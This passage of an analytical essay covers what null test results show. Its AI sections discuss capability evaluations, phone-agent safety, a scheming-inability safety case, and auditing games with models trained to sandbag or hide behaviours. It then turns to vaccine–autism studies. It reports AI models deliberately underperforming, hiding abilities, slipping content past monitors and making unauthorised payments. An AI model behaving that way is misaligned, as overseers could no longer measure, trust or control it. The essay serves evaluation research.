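Evaluators who don't know a test's sensitivity have to average over their guesses. Suppose they start with a 30% probability that the model has the skill, and think the test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. The average chance of missing the skill is then 45%, and if the test doesn't find it, the probability that the model has it falls to about 16%. To get down to 1%, they would need a test that finds the skill nearly 98% of the time, and some reason to believe that it does.

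### Too little time and too few tries

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason for a test to miss a skill. For example, a model may fail because it ran out of computing time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute. It measured computing effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about a million on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million and 10 million respectively, and let models submit revised answers.

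Scores kept rising as budgets increased well beyond the usual levels, both on the two benchmarks and on tests of cybersecurity and command-line work. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The same test, with the same small budget, can therefore become less sensitive with each generation of models.

Some of these gains came when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. Someone breaking into a computer gets that kind of feedback, because the attack either works or doesn't, but someone following a model's advice on biology may not get it. McFadyen and colleagues also ran their main tests without feedback, and repeated submissions improved scores on every benchmark.

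They suggest reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not found the limit of what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a curve can also flatten because the software limits the number of steps or handles long tasks badly.

A test is also more likely to detect an ability if the model gets several attempts. Stein-Perlman (2025) notes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing under that rule, compared with 10% if it gets only one try. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated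 it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Another of Stein-Perlman's examples comes from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. On part of it, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models, although Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

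*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless the elicitation is described.

### Refusals and substitute tasks

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. They compared the answers with the responses to the same questions rewritten as realistic requests for help with chemical weapons.

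OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the harmless versions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who saw only the responses to the dangerous requests might think that o1 knew as little as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Refusals protect the public until a user finds a way around them, and that user can then get whatever information the model can provide. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to test models both before and after adding safeguards. They found that most companies reported only one of these tests. OpenAI had reported both for o1, Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without clearly defining the term, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations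 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends giving testers versions that answer without a jailbreak.

Tests can also miss a skill because they measure something else. Evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a biological attack, so they use proxy tasks, such as written questions about laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory. When proxy tasks leave it unclear how much a model helps people with a difficult task, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests measuring that help.

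Failing a proxy task is strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous if the proxy is an easier step that any dangerous model would have to manage. If the proxy is harder than the real task, or needs unrelated skills, a dangerous model could fail it too. Anthropic treated a set of challenges in exploiting software flaws as the first kind of proxy, saying that models without these skills were unlikely to give experts meaningful help with cyberattacks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that a test must at least have an easily understood link between its difficulty and the dangerous capability.

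Developers can also build in a buffer by setting a warning threshold below the danger level. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a model should reach this threshold some months, or some amount of computing power, before it becomes dangerous. A result below the threshold leaves more room for error than one just below the danger level, but the buffer helps only if it is larger than the amount by which the test understates the model's abilities.

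### Phone agents that do no harm

An AI system can cause no harm in a test because it is incapable rather than safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that operate smartphones. In one example, a user asks an agent to download a song, and a page appears that requires a paid subscription. A safe agent would ask the user before paying, and an unsafe one would tap the subscription button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but only because it has failed to do anything useful.

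Tang and colleagues collected 700 such moments from real phone interactions in more than 130 apps. They asked eight agents for their next action and sorted the answers into those three outcomes. The table shows the results for four of the agents on the 684 moments that could be scored automatically. The "harmless" column combines the safe actions and the failures to act.

| Agent | Harmless | Safe action | Unsafe action | Failure to act |
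|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 58.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

By harmless outcomes alone, AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini, although Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often.

To check whether the third outcome really reflects inability, Tang and colleagues compared it with the agents' success on ordinary phone tasks. Agents that did better on those tasks were also more likely to act at all, whether safely or unsafely (correlation 0.906). The researchers also removed the screenshots in 200 of the moments, so the agents could no longer see the phone. Failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, and unsafe acts fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. A test that counted only harm would have scored the agents as much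 safer without the screenshots. But safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%, and unsafe acts were still nearly a fifth of the actions the agents took, so their judgement had hardly changed.

The category measures more than inability. When Tang and colleagues changed the instructions to let agents act without asking when the user had already authorised the action, Gemini's failures rose from 30.0% to 46.5%. Some "failures" were also requests for the user's input, which might count as caution, but counting all 98 as safe lowered the correlation only to 0.873.

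Tang and colleagues also conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices, because its correlation with the share of safe actions was only 0.239. But with eight agents, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the study could easily have missed a strong relationship. This part of its conclusion is therefore a weak null result, though the AutoGLM comparison doesn't depend on it.

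### When the model might be hiding the skill

Evaluators usually assume that a more capable model is more likely to pass a test, but this assumption fails if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Sandbagging well takes some skill, including the ability to recognize an evaluation, so a test that works on weak models might fail on the more capable ones, which matter most.

This problem is central to a dispute about a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

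DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else, and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. The model DeepMind tested performed poorly on five tests of stealth and 11 tests of situational awareness. DeepMind inferred that the model lacked both abilities and therefore could not cause such harm even if it was misaligned.

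In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using methods from safety engineering. They judged two of the stealth tests informative. One required the model to hide what it had done after breaking a rule, and the other required it to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A very stealthy model should do well on both, so poor results are evidence that Gemini wasn't very stealthy.

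They gave the other three tests much less credit. A model might fail a test of long-term strategic rule-breaking because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks stealth. They considered the remaining two tests weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

Nine of the 11 awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues counted the 11 as only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools, or because it lacked information that it would gather over many sessions in real use.

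They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. To judge this, they asked how much more likely the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. But they published no ratios, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another.

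Their complaint about circular reasoning concerns sandbagging. A model with the abilities in question could fail the tests on purpose, and they think it would have a reason to. They write that the safety case, which takes the failures at face value, "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". They apply the word "circular" to a related problem with oversight. If AI models help to write the monitoring software and the tests, a misaligned model could weaken the safeguards meant to catch its successors.

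Sandbagging is a strong objection, but the tests still provide some evidence unless every capable model would hide its ability. Suppose again that a model has a 30% chance of being capable before the test, and that the test detects nine in ten capable models that don't hide their ability. If one capable model in ten would hide it, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, and a model that fails the test has about an 8% chance of being capable, instead of 4%. If half would hide it, the chance is 19%, and if all would, it stays at 30%. DeepMind therefore needed a separate reason to think hiding was unlikely, and Barrett and colleagues found none in the safety case.

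DeepMind had acknowledged many of these weaknesses. It said that sandbagging, poor elicitation and evaluation awareness could have made its results misleading. It also noted that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It still expected the argument to hold in the near future, and called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. Its claim covered only immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing the tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

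They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for deployment and, to guard against confirmation bias, set out to show that the system was not safe. They say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure, far more than 16 tests can provide. The tests are more useful as research on whether current models show signs of stealth.

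Better tests would not fix every gap in the argument. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model with too much access could cause severe harm without the abilities that DeepMind tested. They point to cases like that of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million without anyone being stealthy.

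### The missing step in company reports

In the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised in June 2025, the results were often not null. OpenAI said that its models were only close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said that models were close to the maximum score on the fourth. It did not explain how it concluded that the model was still below the danger level, or which results would have changed that conclusion.

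Google DeepMind cited scores from six multiple-choice tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, but did not compare those scores with human scores. Gringras predicts that relying on multiple-choice tests will lead evaluators to misjudge dangerous capabilities, but has not tested this. Anthropic named thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. It called one biology test too easy to rule out danger for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not repeat the warning when it reported results for Claude 4.

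A score below a threshold is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored above it, and in each case readers needed to know whether that was so. A conclusion that a model is safe can still be correct when readers can't follow the reasoning behind it. Stein-Perlman accepts that DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company did not give its thresholds, and says that even the model in the Naptime example, whose score rose from 5% to 100% with better elicitation, did not have dangerous cyber capabilities.

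Other reviews have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports omit important context, such as how much access the evaluators had to the model and whether they had conflicts of interest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent company reports with a proposed reporting standard and still recommended more transparency in some areas. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers now say that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Stein-Perlman's complaint is less pressing for those developers' models, but it applies just as much as before wherever a company says that a model is below a threshold.

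### Planting the capability first

The most direct way to learn a test's sensitivity is to try it on cases where the effect is known to be present. Laboratories routinely do this with positive controls. A technician checking water for bacteria also tests a sample known to contain them, and if that sample comes back clean, the other clean results mean little. For AI models, researchers can plant a skill or behaviour in a model and see whether evaluators who weren't told about it find it.

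Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this for deliberate underperformance. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two and was not allowed to retrain the models.

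The evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one that was hiding its ability, but wrongly accused all three honest ones. The only model they cleared was also hiding its ability. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Retraining was better at revealing ability than at exposing deception. After training on a single correct example of the task, both underperforming models performed at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But evaluators who only want to know whether a model can do a dangerous task don't need to know why it failed before, so they can still use retraining if they have a correct example.

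This success rests on very few models. Finding two planted skills out of two is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true sensitivity of only 22%. If a test that weak found nothing, it would lower a 30% probability that the skill is present only to about 25%. To show at the same confidence level that sensitivity is above 90%, evaluators would need to find the skill in 29 models out of 29. Taylor and colleagues say that their study is too small to estimate detection rates. They also warn that models with planted underperformance may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

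In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide a larger set of controls. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, which the models do not admit to when asked directly. They then measured how often an automated investigator found the behaviour with different tools. The success rate varied greatly with how they had planted the behaviour. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and further training against discovery made behaviours even harder to find.

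These results concern hidden tendencies rather than hidden skills, so they do not measure the sensitivity of tests for dangerous capabilities. They do show that a sensitivity measured on one kind of planted case may not apply to another. A detection rate from positive controls is therefore most useful when evaluators plant the skill in several ways and report the rate for each, including the hardest to detect.

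## Do many null studies add up?

A single null result can come from a weak test, so people arguing that something is safe often cite the number of null results. The best-known example is the research on vaccines and autism. Suspicion of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) spread after a 1998 paper that its journal later retracted. By November 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, with over 5.6 million participants, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Forty studies are much better evidence than one if their errors are independent, but not much better if the same error could affect them all.

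### What the largest studies exclude

*Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen et al., 2019) followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. It used national registers to identify which children had received MMR and the 6,517 who had been diagnosed with autism by August 2013. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02) after adjusting for age, sex, birth year, other vaccines, siblings with autism and other risk factors.

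If chance were the only source of error, the interval would rule out an increase of more than 2%. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase means two more diagnoses per 10,000 children. The study does less to rule out a benefit, since the interval includes a reduction of up to 15%.

A small average increase could still be a large one for a few children. Suppose the vaccine multiplies the risk by R in a share f of children and does nothing to the rest, and that the affected children would otherwise have an ordinary risk. The overall ratio is then

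1 + f × (R − 1)

For the overall relative risk to stay below 1.02, f × (R − 1) has to be below 0.02, where f is the fraction of children affected and R is the relative risk among them. A vaccine that affected one child in ten could therefore raise those children's risk by less than 20%, but one that affected one child in a hundred could almost triple it.

Hviid and colleagues therefore also looked at particular periods after vaccination and at the children most often proposed as vulnerable, such as those with an autistic sibling or other risk factors. They found no consistent increase in autism in any of them. These comparisons are less precise, and a subgroup with 5% of the diagnoses and the same share of unvaccinated children would have an interval of roughly 0.67 to 1.50 around a ratio of 1. The headline of a press release reposted by Neuroscience News, *MMR vaccine and autism link debunked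 again*, reported a lower risk in a subgroup of girls, but one favourable result among many subgroups is weak evidence of protection.

Five years earlier, *Vaccines are not associated with autism* (Taylor, Swerdfeger and Eslick, 2014) had pooled five cohort studies with 1,256,407 children and five case-control studies with 9,920 children. A cohort study starts with children who did or did not get a vaccine and looks for later diagnoses, while a case-control study compares the past vaccinations of children with and without autism. Some studies examined MMR and others thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. The table adds the 2019 Danish result. Because autism is uncommon, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks.

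| Evidence | Exposure | Ratio | 95% interval | Largest increase left open by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish cohort, 2019 | MMR | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.02 | 2% |
| Pooled cohorts | MMR | 0.84 | 0.70 to 1.01 | 1% |
| Pooled cohorts | Thimerosal | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.31 | 31% |
| Pooled cohorts | Mercury dose | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 7% |
| Pooled case-control studies | MMR | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.90 | None |
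| Pooled case-control studies | Thimerosal | 0.89 | 0.78 to 1.00 | None |

In the case-control result for MMR, vaccinated children were significantly less likely to have autism, so the result isn't null. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless count it among the results that do not support a link, and they describe other pooled case-control results as "non-significant" even though their confidence intervals exclude 1. The MMR result may be due to parents being more inclined to skip the vaccine if they notice early signs of autism or already have an autistic child, which would put more autistic children in the unvaccinated group and could hide some harm. I think this is more likely than MMR protecting against autism, because I know of no good reason to expect a reduction of 31%.

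The newest large study covers American children. Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, reports that researchers found no evidence of a higher risk of autism after MMR before the age of two. According to ma.hu's *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak* (2026), they compared these children with others who had not had the vaccine by that age, and followed the records up to the age of eight. If some of the comparison group had MMR later, any harm would be harder to see. The researchers also found no increased risk after a pneumococcal booster. Studying a second vaccine is a useful check on selection bias, because if cautious parents of children with early symptoms avoid both vaccines, both should look protective.

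### Chance averages out and shared bias does not

Even weak null results add up if they are independent. In the invented drug trial with 100 people per arm, a null result multiplied the odds of a five-point rise in illness by 0.85. Sixteen independent null results like this would multiply the odds by 0.85^16, or about 0.07, and lower a 50% probability to about 7%.

Counting null results is a poor way to combine them. Most of the heart attack trials that Altman and Bland described found no significant benefit, but the pooled data showed a clear benefit. It is better to average the studies' estimates and ask how far the average could be from the true effect.

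Let s be the typical chance error of one study and b the typical size of a bias that all the studies share. If k equally large studies have independent chance errors, the variance of their average error is s²/k. The shared bias is the same in every study, so averaging leaves it alone. Variances of unrelated errors add, which gives

total error = √(s²/k + b²)

If each study has an independent random error (s) of 2 percentage points and all the studies share a bias (b) of 1 point, one study has a total error of 2.24 points, and the average of sixteen has an error of √(4/16 + 1) = 1.12 points. The average of a thousand would still have an error slightly above 1 point.

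If every study had its own unrelated bias of the same size, the biases would average out as well, and the total error would be √((s² + b²)/k). In an intermediate case, the literature has four designs, each with its own bias and the same number of studies.

| Number of studies | One bias shared by all | Four designs, each with its own bias | A separate bias in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
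| 16 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Sixteen studies with four designs give a more accurate average here than a hundred with one design, assuming that the designs' biases are as likely to push the result one way as the other. If every design is biased toward missing harm, the average will be biased that way too.

This matters a lot even in a study as large as the Danish cohort. If chance is the only source of error, the study's estimate is about 200 times as probable with no effect of MMR as with a 10% increase in the rate of autism. If bias could also shift the ratio by around 10% either way, the estimate is only about 2.6 times as probable. So I would not put much weight on the 2% limit.

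Larger effects are much harder to hide. If selection had lowered the ratio by 10%, the corrected upper limit would be 1.02 / 0.9, a risk increase of about 13%. To hide a doubling of the risk, selection would have to cut the ratio roughly in half. That would require the unvaccinated children to have about twice the autism rate of the others for reasons that the adjustment for autistic siblings and other risk factors missed.

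### Which of the studies are independent?

Two of the five cohorts in the 2014 meta-analysis are Danish, and together they supply 80% of its 1.26 million children. One covers births from 1990 to 1996 and the other from 1991 to 1998, so the total counts many children twice. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that a sensitivity analysis of the Danish studies did not change the overall result. One of the smaller cohorts and one case-control study also recruited autistic children from the same Yokohama clinic.

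The 2019 cohort starts with births in 1999, so it follows different children, but it uses the same kind of records from the same country. If Danish doctors tend to miss autism in children whose parents avoid vaccines, a second Danish cohort will probably contain the same error. That error would make vaccines look harmful, whereas parents who skip MMR because of early symptoms make it look safe.

Using different comparison groups across studies adds more evidence than including another half million children. One of the Danish cohorts compared children who got a vaccine containing thimerosal with children who got a thimerosal-free version of the same vaccine. All of these children were vaccinated, so parents refusing the vaccine can't explain the result. The British and American cohorts compared children by how much mercury they had received. These studies can have other problems, such as parents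 delaying some doses, but a single selection effect could not easily explain all the results.

The studies also test different claims. A study of thimerosal can't show that the MMR vaccine is safe, so diversity helps most when studies use different designs to test the same claim.

### Are 39 null results too good to be true?

In the online essay *Too good to be true*, Goetz (2014) recalled an infographic in which none of 60 studies had found a link between MMR and autism. Even if there is no link, a test at the usual 5% level will find one by chance in about one study in 20. The probability that 60 independent studies all avoid such a false positive is 0.95^60, or less than 5%, so the unanimity itself looked to him like evidence of bias.

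He then went through the studies cited in six reviews. At least one review accepted 39 of them as usable, and all 39 had failed to find a connection between vaccines and autism. The probability of this is

0.95^39 = 0.14

Three of four further studies had found a connection, but every review that considered the four had rejected them as unsound. Goetz suspected that reviewers look harder for flaws in results they dislike. To test this, he counted words in a review of the sweetener aspartame. The review averaged 57 words of criticism for each study that linked aspartame to disease and four for each study that did not. This difference fits his suspicion, but studies that find a false link may also have more flaws to discuss.

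One commenter replied that a probability this high is unremarkable. Another thought it a warning sign, and argued that a one-tailed test would put it below 0.10, the threshold that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis suggests for tests of a biased literature because they have so little power. But 0.14 is also the wrong number if only harmful findings count as a link. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false finding of harm 2.5% of the time and a false finding of protection 2.5% of the time. The probability of no false findings of harm is then

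0.975^39 = 0.37

Commenters asked where the findings that vaccines protect against autism were, since we would expect about one among 39 studies. Such findings may be among the 39 but counted as "no link". A reader who sorts studies by whether they found that vaccines cause autism will put a protective result in that category, much as Taylor and colleagues did with their pooled odds ratio of 0.69.

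Both probabilities also assume that the studies are independent. If they share children or records, it is less surprising that they all reach the same result. For example, if the studies together had only as much data as 20 independent studies, the second probability would be 0.60.

Adding the four rejected studies gives three findings of a link among 43. A 5% error rate alone would produce about two, as a commenter pointed out to Goetz, who had called three surprisingly low. Three or more would turn up 36% of the time. If only false findings of harm count, we would expect about one, and three or more would turn up 9% of the time. Neither figure suggests that anyone has suppressed findings of a link.

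A better way to check whether results agree too well is to measure how much they vary. Independent estimates should scatter around their average by a predictable amount, and those in a doctored literature might scatter less. In the pooled cohort studies, the scatter was close to that expected by chance (p = 0.45), while the case-control studies of MMR varied more than chance would explain. This check is weak with so few studies, but it gives no evidence that the results agree suspiciously well.

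Goetz's calculation also leaves out how probable the null results would be if vaccines did cause autism. Suppose they did, and each of the 39 studies had only a 10% chance of detecting the effect. The probability of 39 null results would be 0.9^39, or 1.6%, compared with 37% if there were no effect. Getting 39 null results would therefore still cut the odds of harm about 23-fold. One commenter was right that these calculations matter much less than how well each study deals with systematic bias.

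A commenter in the same discussion calculated that if fewer than 2% of children are unvaccinated, a survey of the general population needs about 90,000 children to detect even a halving of the autism rate. The number of unvaccinated children limits the precision, so a total sample in the millions can be less informative than it seems. Case-control studies need far fewer children because they deliberately recruit autistic ones.

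### "Not ruled out"

On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its *Autism and Vaccines* page. The CDC had previously told parents there that studies had found no link. It now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and argues that research has not "ruled out" a role for infant vaccines. Koda reported for CNN that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had directed the agency to make the change. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, and the new wording was still on the page in September 2026.

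The World Health Organization (WHO) took the opposite position three weeks later. Its vaccine safety committee had examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee concluded that, on the available evidence, "no causal link exists", according to extracts from the WHO's announcement in HIFA's *WHO expert group’s new analysis reaffirms there is no link* (2025). This is stronger than its earlier conclusions that the evidence does not support a causal relationship, as summarised in WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

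The argument continued in 2026. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that President Trump had issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism, while Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link. In a survey of 1,904 American adults that month, 55% chose the pediatricians' statement that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% chose the CDC's new wording and 27% were unsure (*Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds*, International Business Times, 2026).

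The CDC has a point that "vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim about all vaccines, and a large study of MMR can't settle the question for a different one. It accepts that reviewers rate the evidence of no association for MMR as strong, though it criticises the studies behind that rating. But for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, it cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link.

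But the null results for MMR and thimerosal also make it less likely that other vaccines cause autism, because they count against some of the ways in which vaccines in general might do so. There is also some evidence on infant vaccines. The British cohort study in the 2014 meta-analysis measured mercury from vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, so children with a higher dose had generally received more of those vaccines by a given age. Those vaccines were older versions, which limits how much the result can show about today's.

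The CDC also objects that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. That is a good reason to want studies from more than one country, but three of the ten studies in the meta-analysis were American, and so is the new study of 2.5 million children. The CDC's complaint that observational studies can't prove causation applies just as much to the associations it cites in favour of a link. One of these is a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among some of the children in a Danish cohort study that found no overall increase in neurodevelopmental disorders. It comes from the study's supplementary tables, which contain many comparisons to choose from. The sensible response is to test that result in new data.

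### What agnosticism demands

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" is logically correct, and an agnostic should avoid claiming that MMR has never contributed to autism in any child. But to be consistent, an agnostic should also say that studies haven't ruled out that MMR prevents autism. The Danish interval extends much further in that direction than toward harm.

The same standard has to apply to everything else. Nobody has ruled out that a particular brand of baby food contributes very slightly to autism. If that meant public agencies couldn't say "baby food does not cause autism", they couldn't describe anything as safe. It would be more useful to give a size, for example that large studies of MMR make an average increase in autism risk of more than about 10 or 20% very unlikely. Parents could then compare any risk that hasn't been ruled out with the known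 risk of measles, and a critic would have to argue for a specific bias that could hide a larger increase.

The Danish results can't exclude the possibility that MMR causes autism in some children and prevents it in as many others. In a population with about 100 diagnoses per 10,000 children, if the vaccine caused 20 more, it would also have to prevent between 18 and 35 for the net effect to stay within the interval.

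I don't think harmful and protective effects could realistically cancel on such a scale. They would have to stay nearly balanced in countries with different vaccination schedules and different children. If the harmed children tended to have autistic siblings and the protected ones did not, the subgroup comparison could have separated them. The repeated null results in different groups are evidence against such a balance, so we don't need to assume that effects don't cancel, an assumption known as faithfulness. The results are much weaker evidence against the vaccine harming a few children and protecting a few others, and it is hard to see what study could rule that out.

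### When ten AI tests count as one

Developers of AI models also cite lists of null results, but the tests behind them are often less varied than the vaccine studies. For example, Google DeepMind cited six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that format fails to bring out practical skill, all six tests can miss it. Barrett and colleagues made a similar complaint when they counted DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests.

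Suppose evaluators start with a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous skill, and each of their tests catches 40% of the models that have it. If the tests miss independently, ten failures leave a probability of 0.3%. Now suppose that all ten use the same elicitation, and that there is a 20% chance that it is too weak for any of them to reveal the skill. Otherwise each test catches half of the capable models, so a single test still catches 40% overall. The probability that a capable model fails k tests is

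0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k

However many tests the evaluators add, this never falls below 20%.

| Failed tests | Tests miss independently | All share one elicitation method | Half use one method, half another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 50 | Practically 0% | 7.9% | 1.7% |

The figures give the probability that the model still has the skill after failing every test. In the last column, whether one method is weak doesn't affect the probability that the other is. In that case, ten failed tests with two methods are stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than fifty with one.

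Different elicitation methods can produce very different scores, judging by METR's and Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 3.6. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is, so averaging several teams' scores would keep much of the error. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should give more weight to the highest valid score.

A shared grader can cause the same problem. If one AI model grades the answers on twenty benchmarks and can't detect a certain kind of harmful answer, it will miss that kind on all twenty. Similarly, if the model being tested recognises one artificial test and behaves differently, it may do the same on the others. Repeating the tests with another random sample of prompts would narrow the confidence intervals without fixing either problem.

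Evaluators can measure how much their tests' misses overlap by running all the tests on models deliberately given the skill. If two tests each miss the skill in 60% of those models, independently of each other, both should miss it in the same model about 36% of the time. If that happens 55% of the time, the tests are failing on nearly the same models, and a null result from the second adds little to one from the first.

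## How often do opposing effects cancel?

Repeating a study with different designs reduces both chance error and bias, but it won't reveal an effect that another effect offsets in every study. According to the measure-zero argument, two unconnected effects will almost never cancel exactly. But in some systems one effect adjusts to the other, and then we should expect them to nearly cancel.

### Animals that keep a quantity steady

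*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares the measure-zero argument to picking a random point on the number line. The chance of picking a fraction such as 1/2 is zero, but people use fractions all the time because they don't choose their numbers at random. Similarly, biologists study organisms that survived, not a random sample of all possible organisms, and many of those survived because they keep quantities such as temperature and salt within narrow limits.

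Her main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's salinity changes with the tides and seasons. These slugs can seal off their outer covering to stop exchanging water and salt with their surroundings, and two pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the concentration of ions steady. The water's salinity affects the cells in several ways, but over the range that the slugs normally encounter, it is unrelated to their internal salinity. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms would have tended to die before reproducing.

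This offset is more stable than the one in Hesslow's example of the pill and thrombosis, which disappears in a population where the pill prevents more or fewer pregnancies. The slug's mechanisms keep working as the salinity changes, so a second study in another estuary would probably find no association either.

Andersen advises researchers who study living things to assume from the start that at least one missing association is misleading. She doesn't estimate how many are, and she doesn't claim that all effects in living things cancel.

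Weinberger answers her with the example of running, which warms the body but also cools it by causing sweating. Animals in which the two effects were badly matched died out, so the effects match in the survivors. If researchers could include the animals that died, the effects would no longer cancel on average, and faithfulness would hold. But a physiologist can study only the survivors, so this reply, like the one about the city's roads, doesn't make a null result any safer to interpret.

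### A thermostat and the weather

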